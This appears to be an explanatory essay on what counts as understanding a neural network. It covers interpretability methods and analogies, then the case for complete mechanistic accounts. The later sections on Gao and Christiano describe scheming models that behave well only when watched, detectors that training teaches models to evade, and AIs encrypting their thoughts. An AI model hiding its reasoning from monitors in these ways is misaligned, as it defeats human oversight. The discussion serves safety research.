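# Clock or engine: what counts as understanding a neural network

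## What researchers can see inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts and their interactions produce its behaviour. Researchers can read every number inside the network, change any of them and run it again, which gives them an advantage over anyone who studies a brain. They still cannot explain how a large network does most of what it does, and they disagree about what would count as a sufficient explanation. Some think it requires tracing the causal role of every part, as one can with a clock, while others think a network is more like an engine, which people understand to different depths for different purposes.

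### Weights, activations and a two-neuron example

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a long chain of simple arithmetic. In a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, the input numbers stand for pieces of text and the output is a probability for each possible next piece. The arithmetic depends on the network's weights (or parameters), which set how strongly each unit affects the units after it. Large models have billions of weights, some of them trillions, and nobody picks the values by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training sets them. Developers start with random weights and give the network text in which it must predict the next word. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely, and this cycle repeats trillions of times. As a result, according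 to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a component produces for a given input. A component is any part of the network that researchers single out for study, such as a neuron, a layer, or an attention head (which moves information from one position in a text to another).

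A very small network shows what all this access is worth. It has one input, x, and two neurons. Each neuron applies ReLU, a function that leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative number into zero. The first neuron computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the network adds the results:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = 3 the activations are 3 and 0, so the output is 3. For x = −2 they are 0 and 2, so the output is 2. Each of these records is a trace, a complete record of what the network does on one input. Someone with only these two traces can't tell what happens at x = 7, and a million more traces would cover only a million more inputs. The five-word description "It computes the absolute value" covers every input.

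Philosophers have tried to explain what the five words add. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) holds that a person understands something better when their mental model of it is more compressed and more accurate, and the five words are by any measure more compressed than the list of traces. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) concedes that if the aim were to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, it would be hard to demand more than a causal account of that set. But that is almost never the aim, because people want a short description of what a system would do in settings nobody has observed yet.

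Research on real networks has the same gap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) contrasts attribution graphs with "global circuit analysis". An attribution graph is a diagram of why a model behaved as it did on one example, whereas global circuit analysis would let researchers reason about the model more broadly.

In the two-neuron network, anyone can get from the weights to the five words by looking, but nobody can do that with billions of weights. In an introduction to the field, Trott argues that having the weights is helpful and perhaps necessary, but that out of context no one knows how any of those numbers relates to behaviour. Finding out takes experiments. Trott therefore thinks the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to tell a House of Lords inquiry that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem for open-source models.

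### Features and circuits

Researchers first have to decide which parts of a network to experiment on. Neurons are the obvious choice, and they work well in the small network, where each has a single job. In real networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers can't read such a network as a programmer reads code because, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains, each neuron contributes to several features in ways that vary with context.

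A feature is a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as a topic or a grammatical role. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets a fairly strict test: the feature's activation must predict the presence of the concept, and changing the activation must change the related behaviour. A feature that passes is one way the network represents the concept, but there may be others. For example, a direction in activation space that controls whether a model refuses requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

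In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several. Suppose two neurons have to store three features. The neurons' activations define a point on a plane, where the three features can have directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this error "interference" and explains when networks store extra features despite it. In one experiment, small networks had room for two features and received five. They stored only the two most important when the features were often present together, but stored more when each feature was rare. The paper also found that simple circuits for the absolute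 value can be in superposition, so even the two-neuron example might be hard to find inside a larger network. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that a neuron can also respond to several unrelated features when the network has enough neurons to represent them separately.

To separate the features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. If h is the list of activations, the autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions D and computes a list of strengths z, mostly zeros, such that h ≈ Dz. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. Researchers then label each candidate feature by checking which inputs activate it. Even if the reconstruction is good, the original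 network may not compute with those features.

A circuit is a set of connected components or features said to carry out one identifiable computation. In the example, the circuit for the absolute value consists of both neurons and the sum. Researchers usually define the behaviour they want to explain by a set of test inputs, and the choice of inputs can change which circuit they find. If every test input were positive, the first neuron alone would pass as the whole circuit. Researchers can show which parts are necessary for the behaviour (it degrades without them) and which are sufficient (they reproduce it when everything else is disrupted), but only for the inputs in the test.

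### Experiments on the parts

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see how the output changes. If an experimenter sets the second neuron to zero, the network still gives the right answer for every x of zero or more but gives 0 for every negative x. The experimenter can infer that the second neuron handles negative inputs.

Researchers also have to choose what to replace the activation with, and some use its average instead of zero. If the inputs are spread evenly from −4 to 4, the second neuron's average activation is 1. Replacing its activation with 1 makes the network wrongly output 4 for x = 3, even though the neuron originally contributed nothing for that input.

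A worse problem appears if the network has a backup neuron. We can add a third neuron that computes ReLU(−x − b), where b is the second neuron's activation, and include it in the sum. Its activation is zero on every input. If we then ablate the second neuron, b becomes zero and the third neuron computes exactly what the second used to. The output does not change, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the second neuron does nothing. This network is a toy, but Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have switched off parts of language models and seen other parts take over their functions.

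Activation patching tests what an activation causes by replacing it with the corresponding activation from another input. Trott illustrates it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Coliseum is in". Researchers record the activations from the first, paste them one at a time into the run on the second, and check whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". If it does, the pasted activation plays a causal part in the answer. Trott cautions that such tests are narrow, and that a component that matters for this task may have a more general role. Patching can also put a network in a state that no input produces. In the two-neuron network, pasting the second neuron's 2 from the run on x = −2 into the run on x = 3 makes both neurons positive at once, which no input does. The output of 5 reveals the second neuron's effect on the sum, but only in that artificial state.

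A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a network's activations. One could train a probe to tell whether "water" is a noun or a verb in a sentence, and compare its accuracy at different layers. A probe can show that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. In the example network, subtracting the second activation from the first gives back x, so a probe can read the sign of the input without error. But the output does not depend on the sign, since it is the same for 3 and −3.

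A steering vector is a direction added to or subtracted from activations to change behaviour. Researchers often compute one by subtracting the average activations on examples of unwanted behaviour from the average on examples of wanted behaviour. Successful steering shows that the direction influences the behaviour, but not how, and Barez and colleagues warn that a vector found on one kind of input may fail on another. In the small network, adding 1 to either neuron's activation raises every output by 1, and someone could do this without knowing that the network computes an absolute value. Adding 1 to the first activation and subtracting 1 from the second changes no output, even though the probe reads the sign along that direction.

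### Three things people mean by understanding

Someone who claims to understand a neural network may mean that they can explain how it produces its output, predict its behaviour on new inputs, or change its behaviour on purpose. When a network has only two neurons, a person can do all three, which makes them easy to confuse.

Someone can predict a network's outputs correctly and still be wrong about how it computes them. Without ever opening this network, they could plot its outputs, notice the V shape and predict every further output. They might then claim that the network squares x and takes the square root, which is false but fits all their predictions. Exposing the error takes an intervention. When one neuron is switched off, the network fails on half the inputs, which the square-root explanation gives no reason to expect. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which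 an explanation matches what the network actually computes. Strictly, saying that the network computes the absolute value isn't a faithful explanation either, because it names the function without describing how the network computes it. That description has to include that one neuron passes on positive inputs, the other passes on negative inputs with the sign flipped, and only one is active at a time.

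*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly argues that understanding something in science means deriving predictions about it from an underlying model, not just making them, and that this comes in degrees. Kepler had some understanding of planetary orbits, and Newton had more, because he showed that elliptical orbits follow from an inverse-square law of force. The absolute value description is closer to Kepler's understanding, and the account of the two neurons is closer to Newton's.

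Researchers can also control a network's output without being able to explain how the network produces it, as the steering vector that raises every output by 1 shows. Explaining a mechanism, in turn, does not guarantee that they can control or predict the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that identifying and causally testing a mechanism does not automatically let researchers control the behaviour, partly because other components may compensate. They also cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, in which AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted its behaviour no better than agents that saw only transcripts. That result applies to current tools, and better explanations might improve prediction.

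Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals, such as more precise control. By this definition, the person with the V-shaped plot does not understand the network, because they don't know its mechanism. A person with a true account of the mechanism also falls short if the account doesn't help them predict the network's behaviour or reach any other practical goal.

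The definition leaves open how much knowledge of the mechanism is enough, and the spare neuron suggests that it depends on the purpose. The neuron's activation is zero on every input, so it can be ignored when the aim is only to predict the intact network, but anyone trying to stop the network from responding to negative inputs will fail until they find it. How much must a person be able to say about how a network with billions of weights produces its output before they can reliably predict or change what it does?

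## What the clock, the engine and other comparisons say about understanding

People often approach the question of what counts as understanding a neural network by comparing the network with something they already understand, and their answer depends a great deal on the comparison they choose. A person understands a clock by tracing how each wheel drives the next. A mechanic and a physicist can both understand an engine while knowing quite different things about it. The clock and engine comparison is loose and has no known author, but researchers use similar comparisons to each, and they draw different conclusions from them about how much of a network anyone has to explain.

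### The clock

In a clock with hands, the minute hand turns once an hour, and gears slow that motion down for the hour hand. Suppose a gear with 10 teeth on the minute hand's shaft drives a wheel with 30 teeth. The wheel then turns once every three hours. It carries a second 10-tooth gear, which drives a 40-tooth wheel with the hour hand on it and slows the motion by another factor of four. The hour hand therefore goes round in

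(30/10) × (40/10) = 12 hours

Suppose a clockmaker replaces the 30-tooth wheel with one that has 32 teeth. The hour hand now takes (32/10) × (40/10) = 12.8 hours to go around once. In 12 hours it covers 12/12.8 of a circle, or 337.5 degrees, so it falls 22.5 degrees behind. If the clock is right at midnight, then at noon the minute hand points straight up but the hour hand is where it should be at 11:15. The hour hand falls another 22.5 degrees behind every 12 hours until, after eight days, it is a full turn behind and the clock is right again. Someone who looked at the clock only at those eight-day intervals would think it worked perfectly, though counting the teeth would let them work out what it shows at any moment.

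The reasoning also works backwards. A lag of 22.5 degrees in 12 hours implies an overall ratio of 12.8. If only one tooth count is wrong, it must be the 30-tooth wheel's, because any other gear would need a fractional number of teeth to produce the same lag (42⅔ for the other wheel, 9⅜ for either of the small gears).

Tracing works this well because each gear turns the next at a fixed ratio, whatever the rest of the clock is doing, and the ratio for the whole train is the product of those ratios. Neurons don't have fixed ratios. In the network that computes the absolute value, for example, the first neuron passes on every change in x when x is positive and none when x is negative. In a large network, the effect of one neuron can depend on many others, and this dependence changes with the input, so a person who had traced all of it on one input would have to trace it again for the next.

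Even a clock's timekeeping can't be explained by its gears alone. The gears explain why the hour hand moves at a twelfth of the speed of the minute hand, but not why the minute hand takes an hour to go round. In a pendulum clock, that depends on the pendulum, whose swing takes a time proportional to the square root of its length. If the pendulum is 0.1% too long, the clock loses about 43 seconds a day, even if the gears are in perfect order. The description "each wheel drives the next" fits the gears but not quite the whole clock, because the gears push the pendulum to keep it swinging and the pendulum lets the gears advance one tooth at a time.

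### The engine

A person could have at least four kinds of knowledge about a petrol engine. The least useful is a parts list, which names the pistons, valves and spark plugs without explaining what they do. A mechanic knows what tends to fail. If a cylinder misfires, the mechanic suspects the spark plug and replaces it, without needing a theory of combustion.

Someone who knows the four-stroke cycle can explain how the engine turns fuel into motion. The piston moves down to draw in air and fuel, up to compress them, down again when the spark ignites them, and up to push out the burnt gas. The crankshaft turns twice in each cycle, so at 3,000 turns a minute each cylinder fires 25 times a second. The cycle also explains why the camshaft, which opens the valves, has to turn at half the speed of the crankshaft. The mechanic may know this ratio only as a fact about fitting the belt.

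A physicist knows something else again. Any engine that runs on heat takes it in at a high temperature Th and gives some of it off at a low temperature Tc. The share it can turn into work is at most

1 − Tc/Th

With burning gas at 1,200 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, the limit on the engine's efficiency is 1 − 300/1,200, or 75%. The limit exists because entropy is a quantity whose total cannot decrease. Drawing 1,000 joules of heat from something at 1,200 kelvin lowers its entropy by 1,000/1,200, or about 0.83 joules per kelvin. The engine has to offset this by releasing heat to its surroundings, which takes at least 250 joules at 300 kelvin, so at most 750 joules are left for work.

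The same limit applies to a steam engine or a turbine working between those temperatures. Someone who traced every part of one petrol engine could find out how efficient that engine is, but couldn't learn from any single part that every possible engine has a limit. The physicist can tell an inventor that 80% efficiency is impossible at these temperatures, but may not be able to help with a misfire. It seems pointless to ask which of them really understands engines without saying what the understanding is for.

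This makes the engine an attractive comparison for people who think partial tracing is enough. Something like a mechanic's repair has already worked on a language model. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. The researchers asked Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it chose 9.11. They had already gathered data on what sort of text activates each place in the model and trained another AI to summarise the results. Some of the places most active on the word "bigger" had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and as a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these activations, the model gave the right answer. They didn't need to know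 how the model compares numbers in general. Yudkowsky applauded the work, but thought that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program and that it brought nobody closer to knowing how a language model holds a conversation.

The comparison with an engine can also make partial knowledge look safer than it is. A mechanic's knowledge comes from many engines of similar design that have failed in similar ways, and it doesn't cover new kinds of fault. A misfire is easy to notice, but a faulty network can work normally until it receives the one kind of input that exposes the fault. Engineers have all four kinds of knowledge about engines and know how those kinds fit together, but nobody has shown that a large network has anything like a four-stroke cycle. Some researchers hope that a theory of learning will do for networks what thermodynamics did for engines, but people built working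 steam engines for more than a century before they had thermodynamics.

### Gears without every gear

Many people who write about AI safety call a good explanation "gears-level", which sounds like the clock's standard. The *Gears-Level* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, traces the term to the essay *Gears in understanding*. The essay is about how tightly the parts of a person's mental model constrain each other. It gives three tests. If the model made a wrong prediction, how much could you infer from the failure? Can you coherently imagine that the model is right but one of its variables has a different value? If you forgot the value of one variable, could you work it out from the others?

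The clock passes all of these. The lag of 22.5 degrees was enough to identify which wheel was wrong. Nobody who accepts the tooth counts can coherently imagine the hour hand taking 13 hours to go around. Someone who forgets how many teeth the first wheel has can work it out from the other three counts, because only 30 teeth would give 12 hours.

The essay's example is a closed box with one gear sticking out at each end. You turn the left gear anticlockwise, but you don't know which way the right gear will turn. Joe looks inside and reports that it will turn clockwise. His report is some evidence, and it becomes stronger if more people look and agree. Then you open the box, trace the gears from one end to the other and find that the right gear has to turn anticlockwise. Now either your picture of the gears is wrong somewhere specific or Joe is wrong, however many people agree with him. Many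 labels for parts of networks are more like Joe's report than like tracing the gears. If a researcher labels a neuron "dates" from a list of inputs that activate it, and it then responds to something else, we learn very little about the rest of the network.

A gears-level model can leave out some of a system's components, because "gears-level" is a standard for explanations at any level of detail. The essay describes a spectrum from scattered facts to a system of axioms, and places an ordinary person's knowledge of their own mother somewhere in between. A tightly constrained model can also be false, since the tests measure how well its parts fit together, and checking its accuracy takes experiments.

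Explaining a machine by its gears already means choosing a level of detail. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that when someone asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, it would be silly to start with quantum fields, because the person wants to know about the gears and not the atoms. But the same page also uses a standard much closer to the clock's. It claims that the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have given the entire meaning of every number in it, whereas interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of that level (by the page's own account, this figure is not a calculation). Even if this is right about Deep Blue, knowing what every number meant did not let the engineers foresee its moves. They would have had to carry out its enormous search themselves, which would have enabled them to beat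 Kasparov without the computer.

### Compiled programs and laptops

Software is a closer comparison than clockwork, because a program, like a network, must handle many different inputs. Programmers write source code with named variables, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of numbers that a processor can run. Reverse engineers start from the binary and try to work out what the program does. Olah argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that interpretability researchers have nearly the same job. In this comparison, the weights are the binary, the network's architecture is the processor, the activations are the contents of memory, and features are the variables.

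Olah takes the comparison with reverse engineering seriously mainly because reverse engineers can work out what a program does on more inputs than anyone could check. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. A program that counts the ones in a list of 100 zeros and ones has 2^100 possible inputs, about 10^30. But the code is a few lines long, and someone who reads it knows what happens on every input. The weights of a network are also a finite description of everything it does, so in principle researchers can understand its behavior by studying them, even if there are hundreds of billions of them.

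To understand code, though, a reader has to know what the variables are. The line y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. A reverse engineer has no variable names and may not even know where in memory one variable stops and the next begins. For this reason, Olah thinks that dividing a network's activations into pieces that make sense separately is arguably the central task of the field. Other researchers put more weight on modularity, the division of a system into parts that interact little. Olah agrees that modularity helps, but he considers a program written as one giant function merely hard to understand, while one whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables seems "terrifying" to him.

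This standard is demanding, and in some ways it is the standard for understanding a clock. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) described a car detector in an image-recognition network that responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. An audience member seems to have asked why anyone should trust the labels "window" and "wheel". Olah replied that researchers can check those detectors against the ones that feed them, and can trace back to the input if they want, though this takes a lot of work. Researchers understood the circuit for curve detectors well enough to write a replacement from scratch. But Olah does not expect anyone to do this for a whole network at once, since any interesting network is probably harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The plan is to understand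 small portions and gradually extend them.

Olah points out a weakness in the comparison between neural networks and compiled programs. A compiled program comes from source code whose variables somebody chose, and computers handle memory in bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related information together. Training produces a network's weights directly, without source code. A tidy set of variables recovered from a compiled program is therefore probably close to what the programmer had in mind, but interpretability researchers can't use that reasoning to support a tidy set of features.

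We don't expect any one person to understand a complicated machine completely. Probably no one could follow a laptop all the way down to the logic gates as it loads a web page, so by the clock's standard, perhaps nobody understands a laptop. Still, it would be odd to call laptops a mystery to the companies that make them. One engineer knows the memory, another knows the display, and each works from a short description of what the other parts do. They can treat occasional hardware errors as random noise without explaining each one.

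I think this is a good reason not to demand that one person understand a whole network, but it is only partly reassuring. Engineers had most of those short descriptions before they had the laptop, because they built it from parts that earlier engineers had already worked out. A trained network is more like a laptop that somebody found in 1850. The short descriptions can also be wrong in ways that matter. Programmers usually know what each line of their own code is supposed to do, and they still write bugs, often because some part does not behave exactly as described.

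### Repairing a car or taming an elephant

If a thing is so much easier to understand when you build it from known parts, perhaps researchers should build AI that way instead of taking networks apart. *Cars and Elephants* (Krueger, 2022) makes this case with an admittedly "handwavy" analogy. You want a safe vehicle, and you have a broken-down car and a perfectly healthy elephant. You could replace the car's bad parts, or you could study the elephant until you know how to make it behave safely and predictably. Krueger thinks mechanistic interpretability is like working on the elephant. The car stands for systems that people assemble from modules and formal rules they already understand, an approach Krueger associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

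The argument is a dilemma about whether simple principles underlie intelligent behaviour. If they do, it is unclear why extracting them from a neural network would be easier than deliberately building them into a system. If they don't, taking networks apart will not produce systems that are both safe and competitive. Krueger suspects they don't, because notions such as fairness may not reduce to anything simple and precise.

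Several researchers replied under the post, including John Wentworth, who rejected the idea that we have a car at all. He compared what we have to the car in *The Flintstones*, which moves only because of the legs underneath. In his view, nobody knows the mechanics, thermodynamics and chemistry needed to build an engine, and the reason to study the elephant is to learn them. Krueger answered that this makes interpretability much harder, since we would have to learn those principles from its tools. Krueger added that most people in the field give a different reason for their work, which is to catch a model doing something bad, such as deceiving its users.

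LawrenceC, another commenter, also argued that nobody knew how to build a car that could do many of the things GPT-3 did, while the elephant really was working. This reply looks stronger now than in 2022, since trained networks have moved much further ahead of anything people have built from parts they designed. Koen Holtman took Krueger's side, comparing a deep network to a program that an amateur kept adjusting until it passed every test. He argued that engineers who need to prove software is safe gave up long ago on proving it for code like that, and instead write code in a way that makes the proof possible.

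The dilemma also leaves out a possibility raised by Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He thinks a network might consist of understandable pieces, and researchers might be able to explain any behaviour by a combination of them, even if people could not have worked out which pieces to make or how to connect them. Similarly, a person can follow a proof they could never have found. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, a short follow-up, Krueger allows that there may be an argument of this kind, but thinks it would probably assume that researchers can tell a good interpretation from a bad one. It is much less clear that explanations of networks are easy to check, as proofs are.

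Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on using models' internals at Redwood Research, objected that Krueger was assuming interpretability is useful only if people can understand every part of a system's thinking. Greenblatt argued that people can get some evidence about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was" as the next word. Krueger replied that we probably do need to know that.

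Greenblatt would clearly be right about a car. A mechanic can check the brakes without knowing how the radio works, because the designers kept the two separate. An elephant is a less obvious case, since a change in its digestion might well affect its temper. Researchers have to find out by experiment, not by analogy, whether lying and grammar are separate in a language model.

### Biologists with a radio and a microprocessor

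The elephant follows older comparisons with living things. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mechanistic interpretability*, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described their approach in 2020 as "inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology", with features in place of cells. *If Anyone Builds It* calls interpretability researchers the biochemists of AI, because they take apart an undocumented system that no human designed. Olah argues for patience by pointing out that cells are extremely difficult to understand, yet nobody concludes that understanding them is impossible.

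Biology suggests a looser standard for understanding than a clock does. Biologists have learned a great deal about cells without tracing every molecule, and much of it is useful in medicine. We can test whether their methods are good enough to explain a system that processes information by applying them to a device that engineers already understand.

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) used a thought experiment to propose a mechanic's test of understanding, which is whether you can fix the thing. Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and saw confusion in the field grow as discoveries accumulated. By the time of the essay, researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers on apoptosis a year, and Lazebnik observed that this left reviewers as overwhelmed as the authors. Lazebnik suggests that biologists faced with a broken radio would, among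 other things, get many identical radios, shoot them with small metal particles from close range, and try to match the damaged components to the resulting faults. An electronics engineer would not work this way.

The joke's serious point is that breaking a part shows where a function is vulnerable but may show little about how it works. A radio goes silent whether its loudspeaker or its battery fails. Still, the radio is a thought experiment, so readers can reject its outcome.

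*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran in the Atari Video Game System. Enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. From this they built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They had the complete wiring diagram, and could record the state of every transistor and remove any of them. Researchers have comparable access to neural networks, but no neuroscientist has it for a brain.

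They first removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. If they tested every transistor, as a figure caption indicates, removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some transistors were necessary for just one game, so an incautious experimenter might conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

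No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose that, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong happens to add two numbers large enough to need the last digit of an adder while it is starting. Removing a transistor that handles this digit will then stop only Donkey Kong, though a fourth game might change the result. The experiment correctly identifies a cause of the failure, but it would be wrong to conclude that the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong.

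Other methods did no better. Some transistors switched at a rate that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as some cells in the visual system do, but none of the five that the paper shows had a direct role in setting brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip got some connections right, but in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator (where the chip keeps results) on its other registers. Another method, which reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying signals, recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. This was a real finding, but without already knowing how processors work, it would be hard to say what either signal was for.

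A computer engineer knows, roughly, that a processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. As Jonas and Kording note, this account mostly ignores what individual transistors do. It is more like explaining an engine by its four-stroke cycle than explaining a clock by listing its gears, though an engineer could trace it down to any given transistor.

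Jonas and Kording raise several objections to their own experiment. Unlike the processor they studied, a brain is noisy, is a product of evolution, and has many kinds of cell instead of one kind of transistor. They therefore advise caution in applying the result to brains, though they see little reason to expect the methods to work better there. The games were also poor test cases, because even starting a game involves many different operations. Removing transistors might have been far more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one operation. They also used standard methods fairly naively, without any hypothesis about what they were looking for. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained an adder might have been able to find it.

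The objection about the games applies less to research on language models, where experimenters can choose inputs that isolate one thing, like the pair of prompts about the Louvre and the Coliseum. The lack of a hypothesis is harder to overcome. Trott thinks a complete map of the brain, like a network's weights, is helpful but not enough without experiments. Jonas and Kording had the map and the tasks but lacked the idea of an adder. A defender of complete tracing could fairly reply that they never traced the chip, since recording a transistor and removing it is not the same as explaining its causal role. I agree, but by that standard a complete set of such experiments on a neural network would not be complete tracing either.

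### Parts without a designer

Clocks, engines, laptops, radios and microprocessors all have parts that somebody designed, and whoever designed a gear knew what it was for. This is why Jonas and Kording could tell that their methods had failed. Nobody designed the parts of a neural network, so if a researcher proposes that some group of neurons adds numbers, no engineer can confirm it, and the researcher can only check it with more experiments.

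Designers also have reasons to keep things simple that may not apply to training. Few engineers would put several copies of the same mechanism in different parts of a machine unless they wanted spares, but according to Quanta Magazine, researchers have found many separate groups of components in language models that do exactly the same thing. Models also sometimes use different procedures for slight variations of one task, for no apparent reason. Quanta compares this to checking the weather before brushing your teeth because you always use a pink toothbrush on rainy days. Someone who had traced one procedure would have good reason to think they understood the task, but would be wrong about the variations that use a different one.

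Animals have no designer either, so an elephant is closer to a network than a car is in this respect. Networks also differ from machines in that one part may do many jobs. The transistors in an adder are used in every game that adds numbers, but they do the same thing each time, which isn't true of neurons when features are in superposition. Neurons are then the wrong parts to trace, and researchers first have to work out what the right ones are. Olah worries that as long as they can't do this, a network could always turn out to have behaviours nobody knew about. Repairs are harder too, because switching off a neuron to fix one fault may interfere with several other things the network does, whereas a mechanic can change a spark plug without affecting the steering.

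## The view that understanding requires a complete account

If a network can always turn out to have behaviours nobody knew about, one response is to keep studying it until nothing is left to explain. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, calls this "ambitious mechanistic interpretability", and its goal is to fully understand how neural networks work. Gao defended it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), after some researchers had moved to work with more immediate uses. Gao has no watertight definition of full understanding and allows that it might not be possible.

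### Why Gao wants full understanding

One of Gao's reasons is that researchers often can't tell what a model is doing from its behaviour. A model that is scheming (pursuing its own goals while pretending to cooperate) may give the same answers as one that is cooperating. Gao compares testing from the outside to debugging a program by having it print a few values at a time, which takes many experiments and can mislead the programmer. With a debugger, which lets them stop the program and look inside, programmers quickly discover assumptions they didn't know they were making.

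The other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of which changes would break it. Gao compares relying on a method without that knowledge to fixing software by switching settings that sound relevant until it runs again, with no idea when it will next stop.

Both are good reasons to know more about mechanisms, but it is less clear that they are reasons to know everything. Programmers regularly use debuggers on programs they only partly understand. A commenter under the essay similarly said that a vision for debugging would look quite different from one for full understanding.

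Gao thinks the field can make progress without a definition, as long as it has measures that are hard to satisfy, and he proposes two. For features, researchers write an explanation of when each one activates, predict its activations from that explanation alone, and run the network on the predictions in place of the real values. If the explanations are right, the network should perform as well as before. For circuits, he proposes a test called causal scrubbing, or a successor to it. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones and make them stricter over time. Gao considers this healthy for a field, but he admits it creates an incentive problem because nobody wants to publish a circuit that passes a stricter test but looks no more impressive than the last one.

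### What the unexplained part could hide

The safety argument for completeness is older than Gao's essay. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), Paul Christiano, who now runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote that his main fear was a powerful AI deliberately doing something destructive that no one wanted. He doubted that this could take people by surprise if they had a "reasonably complete story" about how the network was thinking. They would see that the model behaved well in training only because it was being watched.

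A partial account is less reassuring because researchers explain the easy parts first rather than choosing parts at random. Christiano worried that as models grow, their most interpretable parts become easier to understand while the least interpretable parts, "where in some sense we should be aiming", become harder. Ordinary tests may also fail to detect the dangerous part, just as they miss the spare neuron in the absolute-value network, which stays at zero until another neuron is switched off.

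Commenters on Gao's essay add that partial methods may stop working when developers start to rely on them. One argued that training a model until a detector no longer finds bad thoughts may only teach it to have bad thoughts the detector misses. This commenter hoped that a deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers fix the cause of a fault. Another warned that an AI might encrypt its thoughts, which would leave nothing to oversee. Encryption would be a problem for ambitious interpretability too, but a complete account would at least show that nobody could read a large piece of the computation.

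Christiano restated the case in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and offers ARC's programme as a backup. He worries that training can only reward or penalise what a model does on the inputs it gets, so a model that wants to avoid penalties can behave exactly as its developers want on those inputs. ARC plans to find a mechanistic explanation of why a network does well in training, use it to predict what the network would do on other inputs, and train against those predictions.

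The plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Suppose you simulate billiard balls and are surprised to find that they gather on one side of the table. Christiano says people have eventually explained the result in essentially every such case, and he thinks a network with trillions of parameters differs only in being more complex. He considers the first bet very likely to be true. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Training found the network by a search, so perhaps a similar search could find its explanation. He gives this bet less than even odds. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time to matter.

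Even a complete explanation of the computation might not identify the bad behaviour. A commenter under the post argued that whether an AI serves people's intentions depends on facts outside it. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, and the weights don't determine which. Christiano replied that ARC is starting with quantities that have precise definitions. He has ideas about how to refer to things that lack them, but he called these ideas far from a complete story. His example is the presence of a diamond, as opposed to the observations that suggest one.

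### Three meanings of "complete"

People who ask for a complete account could want an explanation of every component, an explanation of every behaviour, or the ability to answer any particular question given enough time. These demands differ even for the absolute-value network. An account that leaves out the spare neuron covers all of the network's behaviour but not every component. Someone asked what happens when the second neuron is switched off has to find the spare one to answer, but doesn't have to know about it beforehand.

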